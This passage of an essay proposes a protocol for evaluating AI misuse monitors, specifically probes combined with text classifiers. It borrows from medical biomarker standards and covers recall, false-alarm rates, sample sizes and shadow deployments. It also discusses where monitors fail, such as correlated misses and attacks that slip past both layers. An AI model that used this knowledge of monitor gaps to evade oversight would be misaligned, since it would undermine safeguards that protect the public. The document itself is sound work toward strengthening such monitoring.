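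In cancer screening, the effect on deaths is the hardest thing to measure. Pepe and colleagues calculate that a trial needs about 650 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. A lab can't run an equivalent trial on live traffic, because it would have to count the harmful exchanges that every monitor missed. Most public evidence on probes comes from tests on known attacks.

*Criteria for evaluation of novel markers of cardiovascular risk* (Hlatky, Greenland and colleagues, 2009) recommends evaluating a new marker in stages. Researchers first establish proof of concept and validate the marker in new populations, then test what it adds to the standard markers. They next assess its effects on treatment and outcomes, and finally its cost-effectiveness. *Drawing First Blood* (Narins, 2023) applies these criteria to a study of 15 blood markers in 362 patients who received a new heart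 valve. The study found evidence of added value, but no evidence that the results would change anyone's treatment, improve outcomes or justify the expense.

In the update *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models, Biomarkers*, Khan, Greenland and colleagues (2026) point out that a marker is no use in patients who already get the best treatment, because no result would change what the doctor does. Similarly, a probe adds little by flagging a request that the model refuses anyway. A lab should therefore count gains only among exchanges in which the model gave a harmful answer, unless it also uses flags to find and ban attackers.

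Few medical studies meet these standards. Khan and colleagues cite a review of 1,382 heart-disease models, 58% of which had never been externally validated. Tripathy and Patel (2026), in *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, reviewed 42 studies of blood markers in patients with coronary stents. Very few reported any measure of added value, and none reported the full set. One model the review discusses had a C-statistic of 0.768 in the patients used to build it and 0.633 in new ones. Kott, Bishop and colleagues (2022) note in *Biomarker Development in Cardiology* that markers sometimes enter guidelines before prospective studies have shown they are useful.

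### A protocol for monitors

A lab could adapt these standards as follows:

1. Write down whether the probe will replace the text classifier, choose what it reads or change its verdicts, and whether a flag leads to a block or a review.
2. Fix the baseline. It should be the best text monitoring that the lab could get for the same total cost, at its own best threshold, even if the present system is worse.
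3. Choose a range of exchange rates and the smallest gain worth having before anyone sees results.
4. Freeze the probe, the rule that combines it with the text classifier, and the thresholds.
5. Test the frozen system on new data, with attacks by people whose work played no part in training.
6. Report both systems' recall at the operating threshold and the same false positive rate, and the reclassification table with confidence intervals.
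7. Run both systems on live traffic in a shadow deployment.
8. Set a date on which the probe comes out unless it has passed a fresh test.

Cook recommends choosing cut points in advance and checking every measure of improvement on data not used to fit or select the model. Cook also warns that a model must be very precise to tell apart people whose risks are around one in 2,000. Many monitors deal with even lower risks, so a lab should set its threshold by the share of harmless traffic the monitor flags, not by a predicted probability.

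*Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker used for classification* (2008) recommends that laboratories test samples without knowing which came from patients, and that researchers draw both patients and controls at random from the same group of people. For an AI lab, it's just as important that labellers don't see the monitors' scores. Someone who knows that the probe scored an ambiguous chemistry question 0.98 will be more inclined to call it harmful, which makes the probe look better than it is.

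*Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers* shows that researchers can derive target accuracy from net benefit before they run a study. For a monitor, adding the probe is worthwhile, before running costs, if

$$\Delta R > w\,\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\Delta F$$

where $\Delta R$ and $\Delta F$ are the changes in recall and in the false positive rate, $\pi$ is the base rate and $1/w$ is the exchange rate. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the right side is about $10\,\Delta F$. Each extra 0.1 percentage points of false alarms must then buy at least one point of recall. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, it must buy ten.

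When both systems have the same false positive rate, the value of the extra catches only has to cover running costs. For the developer in the previous section with 5 million exchanges a year, repairing a probe after each release costs $64,000 a year. If each catch is worth $5,000, the probe has to add at least 2.6 points of recall. Almost any real gain is enough for a developer with a billion exchanges a year, who needs less than a tenth of a point even at the highest upkeep cost.

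### What each role must show

| Role | What the lab must show | Harmful exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Recall within a preset margin of the text classifier's, for each important kind of harm | About 2,000 per kind, for a margin of 2 points |
| Triage | The probe passes on nearly everything that the text classifier would catch, and saves money at the live escalation rate | 300 to 780 of the text classifier's catches, for a loss below 1% |
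| Add-on | More harmful exchanges gained than lost, and a better result than a second text classifier of similar cost | About 160 to 1,200, depending on the pattern of gains and losses |

A probe that both selects traffic and contributes to the verdict has to pass the tests for triage and for an add-on.

The range for triage comes from how many lost catches the test allows. The earlier test with 300 catches allows none, so a good probe with a true loss rate of 0.3% would fail it about 60% of the time. Passing a test with 780 catches and up to three allowed losses would make the lab just as confident that the loss rate is below 1%, and the same probe would fail it only about 21% of the time.

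### How many exchanges to test

For an add-on, the comparison depends on the harmful exchanges whose verdict changes. In the reclassification table for the example probe, the combined system gained 15 catches and lost 5. If the probe made no real difference, each of these 20 changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least this uneven is

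$$2\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.04$$

This exact paired test excludes the 80 harmful exchanges whose verdict stayed the same. The result is only just significant, because with 14 gains and 6 losses the p-value would have been 0.12.

A lab that plans a test of 100 harmful exchanges and expects this pattern has only a slightly better than even chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, it needs roughly these numbers:

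| Gained per 100 harmful exchanges | Lost per 100 | Gain in recall | Harmful exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 10 points | 170 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 points | 160 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 points | 490 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 points | 1,220 |

Confirming a five-point gain takes three times as many exchanges if the new system misses some exchanges that the text classifier catches, because those misses make the result noisier. A system that can only add to the text classifier's flags avoids this problem, but it keeps all the text classifier's false alarms.

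These figures assume independent exchanges. If each red-teamer writes 20 attacks, and the outcomes of one person's attacks have a correlation of 0.1, the lab needs $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ times as many exchanges, so 490 becomes about 1,400. Recruiting more red-teamers is much more efficient than asking the same ones for more attacks.

The lab also needs to know the false positive rate. To measure a small rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, the lab needs a test that produces about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ false alarms. That requires about 96,000 harmless exchanges if the rate is 0.1%, 192,000 if it is 0.05%, and 9,500 if it is 1%.

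To estimate the monitor's false-positive rate, the lab can run it on a random sample of 96,000 live exchanges and read only the ones it flags. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the sample contains about ten harmful exchanges, so treating every unflagged exchange as harmless barely changes the estimate. Reading the hundred or so flagged exchanges takes under nine hours at five minutes each. The lab should calculate a separate rate for people such as security engineers and biologists, because the overall rate would hide how often the monitor wrongly flags them.

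Pepe and colleagues would accept a marker only if its recall is high enough and its false positive rate is low enough. A lab that does the same should make each test larger than that test would need to be on its own, because a good probe with an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests has only a 64% chance of passing both.

### When only flagged exchanges have labels

Labs can't read every exchange that no monitor flagged, but recall calculated from flagged cases alone can be badly wrong, and the direction of the error depends on which monitor flagged the cases. In the running example, 100 of every million exchanges are harmful. The text classifier catches 60 of them, the combined system catches 70, and at least one of the two catches 75.

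| Exchanges with labels | Apparent recall, text classifier | Apparent recall, with probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 70% |
| Flagged by either system | 80% | 93% |
| Flagged by the text classifier | 100% | 92% |
| Flagged by the combined system | 79% | 100% |

A lab that tests a new probe on its existing records will often have labels only for the exchanges that the text classifier flagged. The probe then seems to lower recall by eight points. None of its 15 new catches has a label, so if the lab assumes that unlabelled exchanges are harmless, it will count those catches as false alarms.

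Pepe and colleagues deal with the same problem in live screening by replacing recall with two measures: the share of all people screened who test positive and have cancer, and the share who test positive and don't. A lab can likewise report catches and false alarms per million exchanges, which are all it needs to calculate the change in net benefit. It can also skip the exchanges that both systems flag, since they cancel out in that calculation. In the example, that leaves 2,520 exchanges per million to read, or 210 hours' work. The ratio of the two systems' catches, 70 to 60, also equals the ratio of their true recalls.

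To estimate recall itself, the lab would have to find the 25 harmful exchanges that neither system flagged among more than 990,000 others. Suppose 20 of them are among the 10,000 exchanges that score just below the threshold. If the lab reads 2,000 of those, it will find about four harmful ones and can estimate that the group contains about 20. If it reads another 2,000 from the remaining 983,000, it will almost certainly find none. Finding none would still be compatible with nearly 1,500 harmful exchanges in that group, which would put true recall under 5%. A lab can therefore use live traffic to show that one system catches more than another, but hardly ever to measure what share of all harm either one catches. To measure that share, labs depend on attacks written for the purpose.

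### The shadow deployment and the expiry date

A shadow deployment tests the gain on real users, and its length depends on the base rate and the developer's traffic. A lab with one harmful exchange in 10,000 has to run both systems on 1.7 million exchanges to collect the 170 harmful ones needed in the most favourable case involving losses. A developer with a billion exchanges a year gets that many in less than a day, though it should run the test for several weeks to include different kinds of use. A developer with 5 million a year needs four months. If it updates its model every three months, the probe will need retesting before the first test is over. At one harmful exchange in 100,000, the test would take more than three years, so this developer would have to rely on red-teaming.

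The existing text classifier stays on during the test and cuts off some answers midway, leaving it unclear whether the rest would have been harmful. To find out, the lab can have the model finish those answers offline, where no user sees them, and label the complete versions. The lab also has to store exchanges that people may have expected to be private. Gao advises controlling access to such logs and keeping as little as possible.

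Once the probe is live, the lab should keep recording what the text classifier would have decided alone, so that it can recalculate the gain at any time without switching the probe off. It should recalculate after every update, and at least once or twice a year. The expiry date puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the probe. Without one, the probe could stay in use by default, because removing a safeguard requires a decision that somebody could later regret.

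### What the labs have published

The table compares the January 2026 papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the protocol. It doesn't cover the safety reports the companies issue with their models, which may contain more evidence.

| | Anthropic (Cunningham and colleagues) | Google DeepMind (Kramár and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Triage, then part of the final score | Replacement or triage |
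| Text baseline | Trained classifiers | Prompted Gemini models |
| Exchange rate | Not stated | Implied by the error weights, which changed after early results |
| Combination rule | Weights tuned on the test exchanges | Cascade thresholds chosen on the test data |
| Recall at equal false positive rates | Charted without values | Error rates at unequal false positive rates |
| Harmful exchanges gained and lost | Not given | Not given |
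| Live traffic | Escalation and refusal rates from a shadow deployment | No results |

Anthropic's evidence comes closer to meeting the protocol, though Google's paper gives more detail on each error rate. For triage, both companies' evidence is fairly good on computing costs but incomplete on how many harmful exchanges triage misses that the text classifier would have caught. Anthropic's evidence for the probe as an add-on would be much stronger if the company published how many harmful exchanges the combined system caught that the text classifier alone missed, and how many it missed that the classifier alone caught.

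OpenAI's 2025 paper by Tillman and Mossing compares ways of building probes but doesn't describe a monitor in production.

Labs have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since describing the attacks a monitor misses would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the numbers of exchanges gained and lost. Both companies presumably have the scores, so counting these exchanges would take very little work.

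### When harm is too rare to wait for proof

One objection is that some harms are too severe for a lab to wait for 490 test cases before deploying a probe, especially if the probe takes almost no compute to run and might stop someone from making a biological weapon.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a developer with a billion exchanges a year adds the example probe and has people review what it flags. Reviewing the 1,500 extra false alarms per million exchanges would cost $7.5 million a year, and upkeep would add about $300,000 at most. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the probe pays for itself if it has a 1 in 13,000 chance per year of preventing one. No test could confirm or rule out a chance that small. A lab that demanded direct proof of prevention would never add text classifiers or any other safeguard against the worst harms.

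But the same argument supports any other safeguard with a plausible chance of working, and the lab can't afford them all. For $7.8 million, it could pay for 130,000 hours of human review, or run a second language model at one cent per exchange on more than three-quarters of its traffic. The second model would also raise false alarms, but it might catch more. So the lab still has to work out which safeguard would add most to the existing ones, and the tests in the protocol are relevant to that, even if they use artificial attacks.

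Extra layers also protect less than they seem to when they fail on the same attacks. A text classifier that misses 20% of attacks and a probe that misses 30% will together miss 6% if their misses are independent, but 15% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, by Alotaibi and Ahmed's formula. The probe still helps, because the classifier alone misses 20%. But a lab that would release a dangerous capability only if fewer than 10% of attacks got through would withhold it with the classifier alone. If the lab adds the probe and wrongly assumes the misses are independent, it will release the capability, so the probe will have increased the danger even though it improved the monitoring.

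Medicine offers some reason for caution about adding a test because it costs little. *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* (Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of randomised trials in which general health checks, which offer many tests to people regardless of risk, had little or no effect on deaths. Pepe and colleagues wrote in 2001 that prostate cancer screening was already in use without firm evidence that it did more good than harm. The comparison is limited, because a lab can switch a probe off in minutes, and a false alarm that leads to a review is much less serious than an unnecessary biopsy.

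I would let a lab add an unproven probe for catastrophic harms on a few conditions. The probe should be able to add flags but not cancel the text classifier's, so that it can't reduce what the classifier already catches. It should raise few flags, and these should go to reviewers. If it flags an additional 0.01% of traffic, reviewing the flags from a billion exchanges costs about $500,000 a year, not $7.5 million. Before launch, the lab should measure the false positive rate, which requires no harmful examples, and check that the probe catches at least some attacks that the text classifier misses. Until the probe has passed the full test, the lab shouldn't count it when deciding whether a model is safe to release or whether to relax another safeguard. The expiry date should still apply, because a year is long enough to commission several hundred new attacks, and a lab that hasn't done so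 by then has probably decided that the probe isn't worth testing.
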